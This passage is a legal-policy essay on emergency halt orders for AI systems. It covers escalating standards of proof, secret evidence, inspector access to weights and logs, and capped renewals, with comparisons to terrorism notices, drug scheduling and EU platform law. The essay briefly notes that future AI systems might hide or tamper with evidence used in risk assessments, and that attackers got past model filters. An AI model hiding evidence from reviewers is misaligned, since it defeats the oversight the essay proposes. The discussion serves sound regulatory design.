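The state should also have to prove more as an order gets older. Urgency excuses thin evidence only at the start, and the costs of the halt change as well. Let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous, *H* the cost of halting a safe system for another month, and *R* the harm from releasing a dangerous one. Continuing the halt is better on average if *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

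*p* > *H* / (*H* + *R*).

Suppose that in the first month *H* is $100 million and *R* is $900 million. A 10% chance of danger is then enough to justify the order. By the sixth month, customers are leaving for good, so *H* has risen to $300 million, while software makers have repaired many of the flaws the system could exploit, so *R* has fallen to $300 million. The state now needs a 50% chance. (All the figures are invented.)

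The argument is much weaker for catastrophes. If *R* stays at $1 trillion, a 0.03% chance is enough to justify a halt even in the sixth month, and an official could justify almost any halt by naming a large enough disaster. The state should therefore have to support its estimates of both the harm and its probability. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Addington* that the standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides, so a legislature might still reasonably keep a lower standard for systems that could kill thousands of people.

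One workable arrangement would be:

| Stage | What the state must show | What the developer must produce | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | Probable cause to expect serious harm | Preserved weights and logs | Agency |
| Review, within about 10 days | The incident or fault is real, and no milder measure would work | Incident records and access for testers | Judge, with a report from a technical panel |
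| First renewal | The system is more likely than not still dangerous | Evidence of any repair | Judge, with new test results |
| Later renewals | Clear and convincing evidence of danger | Answers to the panel's remaining questions | Judge, with new test results |

A developer could try to withhold evidence until the standard of proof rose. The judge should be able to keep the earlier standard in place until the developer cooperates, and to assume that missing logs would have helped the state. A harder problem is that tests are sometimes unreliable, so the state might lack clear and convincing evidence even when a system is dangerous. The panel could reduce that risk by recommending a containment order, which needs less justification because it restricts the developer less.

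### Secret evidence

Officials published no evidence for the June directive, though they may sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a jailbreak lets others use it, and describing a foreign buyer may expose an informant.

Reviewers should make the government choose between disclosing the information behind a pause order and giving up the order. The government already faces a similar choice in prosecutions. Mark and Scher describe how American officials often avoid prosecuting people who leak secrets because a public trial could reveal more of them, so the government gives up its case to keep its secret. If reviewers don't require this choice, the government could keep both the secret and the order, while the company would have to guess what to repair.

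Courts have set some limits on the use of secret evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its wind-farm projects near a US Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. In January 2025, the Supreme Court did not consider the government's classified evidence when it upheld the law forcing a sale of TikTok. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2013 case about frozen assets. It held that if an authority refuses to show its evidence even to the judges, they must decide the case on the material they have.

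For AI orders, a judge should see all the evidence, and security-cleared lawyers and engineers should be able to challenge it on the company's behalf. The company itself should get at least a summary detailed enough for it to know what to fix. Officials can often safely share much more, because the secret concerns the company's own model. Telling Anthropic exactly how someone got past Fable's filter would have helped it repair the filter. If officials won't provide even a summary, the evidence might support the first few days of an order but should not count towards a renewal.

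### Access to weights, logs and staff

A reviewer who sees only a model's answers can learn what it did in a test but not always why. Ortega would give a government agency extensive access to a model's answers and some access to its internals. In his example, a criminal uses an AI system to write deceptive emails to workers at an electricity company, and the developer notifies the agency six hours after discovering this. About 20 days later, when the danger is over, investigators get the full log of the criminal's requests, the model's written reasoning and the raw scores it assigned to possible next words. They use these to work out which part of the request got past the filter, then create new tests that every developer has to run.

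With the model's weights, testers could retrain a copy to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Interviews with staff could show how the company carried out a repair. Ortega notes that the US nuclear regulator placed at least two of its own inspectors at every plant after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

The nearest equivalent in AI is Amodei's plan for outside evaluators inside each laboratory, with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to it, but Perez points out that the plan rests on contract rather than law. Perez wants evaluators to have enforceable rights to inspect models and test methods, contest the company's findings, and get an answer from the regulator. Connecticut will approve up to five independent verifiers in a pilot from 2027 to 2030. Participation is voluntary, and the state can't use the results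 in its own enforcement cases, so they wouldn't help a judge reviewing a state order.

Employees can fill some of the gaps. California and Connecticut now forbid large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection.

Access may become less useful as AI does more of the work. Anthropic acknowledges in its scaling policy that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to hide evidence. In response, it calls for "very high evidentiary standards". Perez replies that a high standard is a poor defence against a system that can tamper with the evidence. Reviewers would need logs that began the day the developer switched the system on and that the system could not alter.

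### What Perez and Ortega leave open

Perez would require everyone who controls part of an AI agent to keep a working way to stop it, and to agree on a joint plan before deploying it. In an emergency, an agency could send orders to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools. Those carrying out an order would have to verify that it was genuine, since someone could forge one to shut down a competitor. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without the halted system. He would also delay certain irreversible effects of an agent's instructions, such as large payments, so that someone could still intervene.

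The orders Perez proposes for cloud companies make the choice of reviewer more important. The cloud company has done nothing wrong and may not care enough to contest the order, while the business whose agent it cuts off cares a great deal. Perez would give prompt review to all "affected parties", whereas H.R. 9917 lets only the company that receives the order ask for reconsideration. But he doesn't specify who would conduct the review, how many days "prompt" means or how much the state must prove. He cites H.R. 9917's procedure as an example of the review he wants, though its first stage is a request to the official who issued the order.

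Perez is more specific about businesses that use AI systems, which often notice failures first. Under the EU's AI Act, they must report a serious incident to the provider before the authorities. He would have them tell both at once, and would give them access to the provider's test records. If they presented credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. The same right would also be useful to a hospital with evidence that a halted system was safe for its purposes.

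Ortega's plan has larger gaps. Developers would report incidents within 24 hours, and the agency would coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require better security. He sets out no appeal, court review, time limit or way to lift a restriction, even though the agency could impose security changes on every relevant developer and a company that had never had an incident might have to redesign its safeguards. He thinks the agency's demands should be proportionate, but he leaves others to work out how to judge that, what standard of evidence to use and whether the agency would have the skills. The plan also covers only systems that are already public, so it would not have applied to the July break-in, which began in an internal test.

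## Should orders expire automatically, and should renewals be capped?

An emergency order against an AI system should expire automatically unless someone independent renews it, and the law should limit how many times it can be renewed. An expiry date alone has done little to restrain other emergency powers. By November 2024, for example, US presidents had renewed one national emergency 45 times. But a cap is safe only if officials have a slower, ordinary procedure for restricting a system that is still dangerous when the renewals run out.

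### Four designs

| Design | What officials must do to keep the order in force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended until lifted | Nothing | The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Lapse with unlimited renewal | Renew it before each expiry date | US national emergencies |
| Lapse with a renewal cap | Renew it up to the limit, then make a new case | British terrorism prevention notices |
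| A cap that only the legislature can exceed | Renew it up to the limit, then persuade the legislature | Michigan's 28-day emergency powers |

A legislature can always change a cap it wrote, but under the design in the last row, the law itself provides for officials to come back and ask for more time in a particular emergency.

The AI Kill Switch Act is also open-ended, although the U.S. House of Representatives text would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

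### Fourteen days, three years and four weeks

American federal judges have long used a capped emergency power, the temporary restraining order, which they can issue without hearing the other side if waiting for a hearing would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, such an order lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it for the same period for good cause, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. To continue the restriction after that, the judge must hold a hearing and grant a preliminary injunction, which can last until the trial. The restriction can therefore last more than 28 days only if a judge has heard both sides or the restrained party has agreed to a longer extension.

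Drug regulators have much longer. The US Attorney General can temporarily place a new substance in Schedule I, the most restrictive legal category, to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. According to Drug Policy Facts, the Attorney General must consider the history and pattern of the substance's abuse, how widespread and significant that abuse is, and the risk to public health. The ban can begin 30 days after a public notice. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Temporary scheduling*, the ban expires after two years. Officials can extend it by up to a year only while proceedings to control the drug permanently are pending, so they can't get the third year just by repeating that the drug is dangerous.

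This scheme has weaknesses. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, courts cannot review the temporary orders, although the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can challenge one during a criminal prosecution. Congress has also doubled the cap, which was one year plus six months until 2012, according to the amendment notes in the US Code.

Congress can exceed the cap for a particular ban as well. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration imposed a two-year emergency ban on a whole class of substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid. On 6 February 2020, the day the ban was due to expire, the president signed a law extending it by 15 months. Congress extended it several more times and made it permanent in July 2025, after more than seven years. At least elected members voted on each extension, though few would have wanted to defend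 a vote that legalised new forms of fentanyl.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a design that would be easier to adapt to AI. Under Article 51(3), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a national regulator can ask a court to temporarily block access to a service. The regulator must first exhaust its other powers and demand an action plan from the company. The breach of the Act must be causing serious harm and involve a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The regulator must give interested parties at least two weeks to comment before it goes to court, unless it is acting at the European Commission's request.

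The block lasts four weeks. The court can let the regulator extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions set by the court. Before each extension, the regulator must conclude that the company has still not taken the necessary measures and that the block does not unduly restrict access to lawful information. It must consider how many people use the service and whether they have good alternatives. Once the extensions run out, the regulator has to make a new request to the court.

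If a court allowed two extensions, the regulator could keep the service blocked for 12 weeks without returning to court. This saves the court's time, but it lets the regulator that asked for the block decide whether to extend it. An AI law could keep the court's limit on the number of extensions and also have a judge decide each one, at least when the order stops a system that many people use.

Article 70 of the same Act sets no cap on renewals. It lets the Commission impose urgent interim measures on the largest platforms for a specified period and renew them as far as this is "necessary and appropriate".

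### Emergencies that presidents renew every year

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows how little an expiry date can achieve. An emergency declared under the Act ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The president can do this any number of times, without new evidence or anyone's approval.

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Iran released the last hostages in January 1981, but later presidents renewed the emergency every year on much broader grounds, saying that relations with Iran had not returned to normal and that the two countries were still carrying out the agreements that ended the crisis.

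The Iran emergency is the oldest of many. By the start of 2019, presidents had declared 58 emergencies under the Act, and 31 of them were still in force. By 2025, more than 40 were in force. These long-running emergencies show that presidents use a temporary power to maintain permanent policies. Most of them support economic sanctions, many of which have wide political backing, so how long they last doesn't prove that presidents have abused the power.

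The original Act was meant to let Congress check the president: both chambers could end an emergency by a vote that needed no presidential signature. After the Supreme Court struck down such votes in *Chadha*, Congress changed the law, and the president can now veto a resolution ending an emergency he or she declared. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress could not override the veto.

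European sanctions also expire every year. On 26 October 2026, the EU renewed its sanctions against Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their associates for another year, according to WAM's *EU Council extends sanctions against Da'esh, Al-Qaeda* (2026). The list covers only 15 people and eight groups, so someone may examine the names before each renewal, but an annual expiry date doesn't require it.

### From two years to five in Britain

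Britain has tried unlimited renewal, a two-year cap and a five-year cap for orders restricting terrorism suspects. From 2005, the Home Secretary could impose control orders on suspects whom prosecutors could not charge, restricting matters such as where they lived and whom they met. Each order lasted 12 months and could be renewed without limit, according to the explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011* (2011).

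Hall (2020) gives the resulting lengths in *Note on Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Bill*. Jonathan Hall was the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who examines how the government uses such powers.

| Time under control orders | People |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 years | 30 |
| 2 to 3 years | 8 |
| 3 to 4 years | 4 |
| 4 to 5 years | 3 |

A third of the 45 people therefore spent more than two years under an order initiated by a minister rather than a criminal court. Some would probably have spent longer if Parliament had not replaced the system in 2011.

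The replacement, a terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIM) notice, lasted one year and allowed one extension. To restrict the person for longer, the Home Secretary had to issue a new notice based on terrorism-related activity since the first one. Hall reports that ministers did this, and they could issue any number of new notices as long as each was based on new activity. His predecessor Lord Anderson had called the two-year limit an "acceptable compromise" even though some of the suspects faced extremely serious allegations. Anderson worried that without the limit, ministers would use the notices as a substitute for prosecution and give no serious thought to how to end them.

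In 2020 the government proposed to remove the cap. Hall objected that the change would matter only when officials could not show fresh activity, so the evidence against a person would get older each year. He pointed out that most people convicted of terrorism offences in 2019 received sentences of one to four years, so someone without a conviction could be restricted for longer than someone who had gone to prison. The government's likely targets were also long-standing radicalisers who were careful during the first two years, rather than the most dangerous suspects.

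Hall told MPs later that month that public safety could sometimes require notices longer than two years, according to Parallel Parliament's *Committee stage & Committee Debate* (2020). He wanted these longer notices to require a compelling case, proof on the balance of probabilities and a court's permission. He also wanted an upper limit or, at least, a stated plan for tapering off the most severe restrictions.

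Parliament chose an upper limit of five years. The *Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Act 2021* allows four extensions instead of one, but the section that raised the limit does not require a court's permission for the later ones. The longer limit applied only to notices served after the change, so ministers could not extend it to people already under restrictions, as Germany had tried to do with M.

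A two-year cap would have shortened the restrictions on 15 of the 45 people under control orders, while a five-year cap would have shortened none. A five-year cap would still rule out the ten-year notices that Hall feared, but a cap has little effect if it is longer than officials would normally want to keep an order.

Ministers now rarely use the power. *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that two notices were in force at the end of November 2025. The cost of surveillance may explain the low number more than the cap does, since Hall noted that limited resources already restrained officials.

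The power itself lapses every five years unless a minister consults the reviewer and others and both Houses of Parliament approve its continuation. The *Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 (Continuation) Order 2021* continued it until the end of 13 December 2026. In *Continuation of TPIM Act 2011* (2021), Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, had called the power "indispensable" for a small number of cases.

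Legislatures and governments elsewhere have also been reluctant to let such powers end. The Parliament of Tasmania extended the state's preventive-detention law in December 2025 with the *Terrorism Legislation (Extension) Act 2025*. The Dutch government wants to make a temporary counter-terrorism law permanent before it expires in March 2027, although the Dutch Council of State called restrictions on people without a conviction drastic, according to Atlasinfo's *Pays-Bas : le gouvernement souhaite rendre permanente la loi antiterroriste administrative*. An expiry date on an AI shutdown power would force a debate every few years, but it would not protect a company if officials had halted its system the year before.

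### One renewal decision in figures

Suppose a regulator has halted a model for three months and must decide whether to renew the order for another four weeks. Its experts think the model would have a 0.1% chance each week of causing $50 billion in harm if released. (All figures in this example are invented.) The expected harm is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a week.

The order doesn't prevent all of that harm, because criminals can use similar models. If half the risk remains, the order prevents $25 million of harm a week, while the company and its customers lose $30 million a week. On these figures, the order costs $5 million a week more than it saves, so the regulator should let it lapse.

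The order breaks even when the weekly chance of disaster is 0.12%, and no existing test of an AI system could distinguish that from 0.1%.

Uncertainty can reverse the answer even if the experts keep the same best guess. Suppose they are 95% confident in the 0.1% figure but see a 5% chance that the true figure is 1%. The average is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1%, which is 0.145%. The order now avoids about $36 million a week in expected harm, more than it costs.

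| What the experts believe about the weekly chance | Average chance | Harm avoided each week | Cost each week | Renew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | $25 million | $30 million | No |
| Probably 0.1%, with a 5% chance of 1% | 0.145% | $36 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01% | 0.055% | $14 million | $30 million | No |

An official who wanted to keep the order could always suggest a small chance that the danger was ten times greater. That is a fair reason for one short renewal while testers investigate, but not for a fifth, because by then the regulator has had months to run the tests.

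The case for renewal also weakens as rivals catch up. With the original 0.1% estimate, the order is worth renewing only while less than 40% of the risk would remain even with this model held back. On release day there may be no comparable model, in which case holding this one back would avoid the full $50 million a week. Open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so an order that was clearly justified at release might no longer be justified six months later.

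A milder order may make the argument about probability unnecessary. Suppose a containment order that turns off tool use would prevent 80% of the harm that a full halt avoids, but would cost only $8 million a week. Containment would then be better than a full halt with or without the 5% chance of greater danger. On the experts' first estimate, containment saves $12 million a week after costs, while the full halt loses $5 million. When the 5% chance is included, containment saves about $21 million a week and the full halt about $6 million.

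A government could still reasonably refuse to decide on expected costs and benefits alone. Most people would pay more than $50 million to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50 billion, just as they pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. The people at risk may also get none of the model's profits. But officials have to state their assumptions to do the calculation, and a judge can then ask for the evidence.

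### If the danger outlasts the cap

A system may still be dangerous when the renewals run out, and releasing it only because of the date would be reckless.

The capped powers that work well convert the emergency order into an ordinary restriction. An injunction replaces a restraining order, and a permanent drug ban replaces a temporary one. Similarly, the FAA replaced its grounding of the 737 MAX with a repair directive. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a licence condition, which might require the company to keep the model off the open internet or sell access only to vetted customers. The company would get a full hearing before the condition began, and could apply to change it whenever it had new evidence.

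The United States does not license AI systems, so regulators cannot restrict them through licence conditions. A law that capped emergency orders would therefore need to create a licence or let a court impose lasting restrictions after a trial. Otherwise, once an order reached the cap, officials would have to either release a dangerous system or find a way around the cap.

Legislators should base the cap on how long the ordinary procedure takes. If they allowed 90 days in total and the hearing usually took 150, even diligent officials would miss the deadline. The drug-scheduling rule is a good compromise because it allows extra time only if the permanent proceedings have begun.

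Legislators could also keep the final decision for themselves, as Congress did with fentanyl. This suits a danger shared by a whole class of products better than a fault in one company's model. Members of Congress can debate whether anyone should sell a type of AI system, but they can't easily judge whether a particular repair worked. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person or company by statute. TikTok made this argument against the law that forced its sale, and a federal appeals court rejected it in 2024, ruling that the law was not a punishment.

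### If the developer waits out the order

A company that knows the latest date an order can end might wait for it instead of fixing the fault. Hall cites an earlier reviewer's report that people subject to TPIM notices may have done this, "biding time" until their two years ended. He asks how long it is fair to restrict people because of what they may be considering doing afterwards.

Waiting for an order to expire costs an AI company more than a quick repair, because its model loses value as rivals catch up, while a repair would let it sell the model now. The worry that companies will wait out a fixed term is more serious for general pauses, because a whole industry can prepare for the same date.

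The Digital Services Act lets a regulator extend a block only if the company has failed to take the necessary measures. This works well against a company that does nothing, but it prevents the regulator from extending the block once a company has done everything it was asked to do, even if its model is still dangerous. A licence condition would then be the right way to keep restricting the model, because the company's conduct is no longer the problem.

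Under a version of Hall's plan for tapering off restrictions, a model could also return in stages, regaining chat before access to tools or payments. A company that waited out the order would then get back only the first and least dangerous stage.

### If the agency issues the order again

Officials can also evade a cap by letting one order end and issuing another. After a judge blocked the 2010 drilling moratorium, the Interior Secretary issued a new one that stopped mostly the same rigs.

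During the COVID-19 pandemic, Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, continued to use emergency powers after a statutory time limit by declaring the emergency again and by relying on a different statute. Under a 1976 law, a state of emergency ended after 28 days unless the legislature extended it. Legislators extended hers to 30 April 2020 but refused to go further. That day she ended the emergency and immediately declared another under the same law, on the same facts. She also relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit. In October, after five months of further orders, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled unanimously that she could not use the 1976 law in this way, and struck down the 1945 law by four votes to three.

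British law has two rules that would prevent the simplest ways of evading a cap on renewals. A new TPIM notice requires fresh activity, so officials can't restart the time limit with the original evidence. If a court quashes a notice and the Home Secretary replaces it, the replacement normally counts as having been extended as many times as the original. The same applies to a notice that the Home Secretary revives. The rule on replacements matters in practice, since Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, reports that the Home Secretary agreed to quash and remake a notice in December 2024.

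An AI law should set one limit for each model's weights and count every order against those weights toward it, including orders under other statutes. Otherwise, if the AI Kill Switch Act had a cap, the Secretary of Homeland Security could reach it and the Commerce Secretary could send an export-control letter the next day that applied "until further notice".

Fresh evidence is harder to define for a model than for a suspect. Testers can nearly always find another fault, so the new evidence should justify an emergency order by itself. A second break-in during permitted testing would meet that standard. So might a discovery that new tools make the stored model much more dangerous than previously known. A repeat of the test that justified the first order would not, though it could support a renewal within the cap.

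### Who pays for a long halt?

Having to pay compensation would give officials a reason to end an order that had stopped being useful. But the US Constitution probably doesn't require it for most temporary halts. In 1981 the agency that plans land use around Lake Tahoe stopped most building on environmentally sensitive land while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. It missed the deadline for the plan and imposed a second halt. The two halts lasted 32 months in total, and landowners demanded compensation for losing the use of their land.

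In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a temporary ban on all use of land did not automatically entitle the owners to compensation. Judges must instead weigh the circumstances, including the owner's loss, the expectations behind the investment and the character of the government's action. The majority worried that automatic compensation would make planners rush their decisions or abandon moratoriums. It suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism".

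The majority also reasoned that land recovers its value when a ban ends. A frontier model usually wouldn't, because after 32 months in storage it would be several generations out of date. Its developer could therefore show a larger permanent loss than the Tahoe landowners. However, the Court had said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of personal property, as opposed to land, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless. A developer would therefore probably lose a claim over a short, well-founded halt, but would have a better chance if officials had kept its model off for a year without good evidence.

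Legislators can offer more compensation than the Constitution requires. Private parties who obtain a temporary restraining order must normally post security, which covers the other side's losses if the order was wrong. The federal government is exempt from this rule, and the AI Kill Switch Act has no compensation clause. A statute could compensate a developer when a court finds that an order never had an adequate basis, or when officials keep a system off past the cap after the developer has made every repair they asked for. It should not compensate a developer for time spent refusing to repair a proven fault.

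At $30 million a week, ten extra weeks would cost taxpayers $300 million. General government funds seem a better source for this money than the regulator's own budget, because officials who had to pay from their own budget might release a dangerous system they couldn't afford to hold. Officials would feel less pressure to end an order paid for from general funds, but releasing a dangerous system to save an agency's budget would be the worse mistake, and legislators would see the bill each year.
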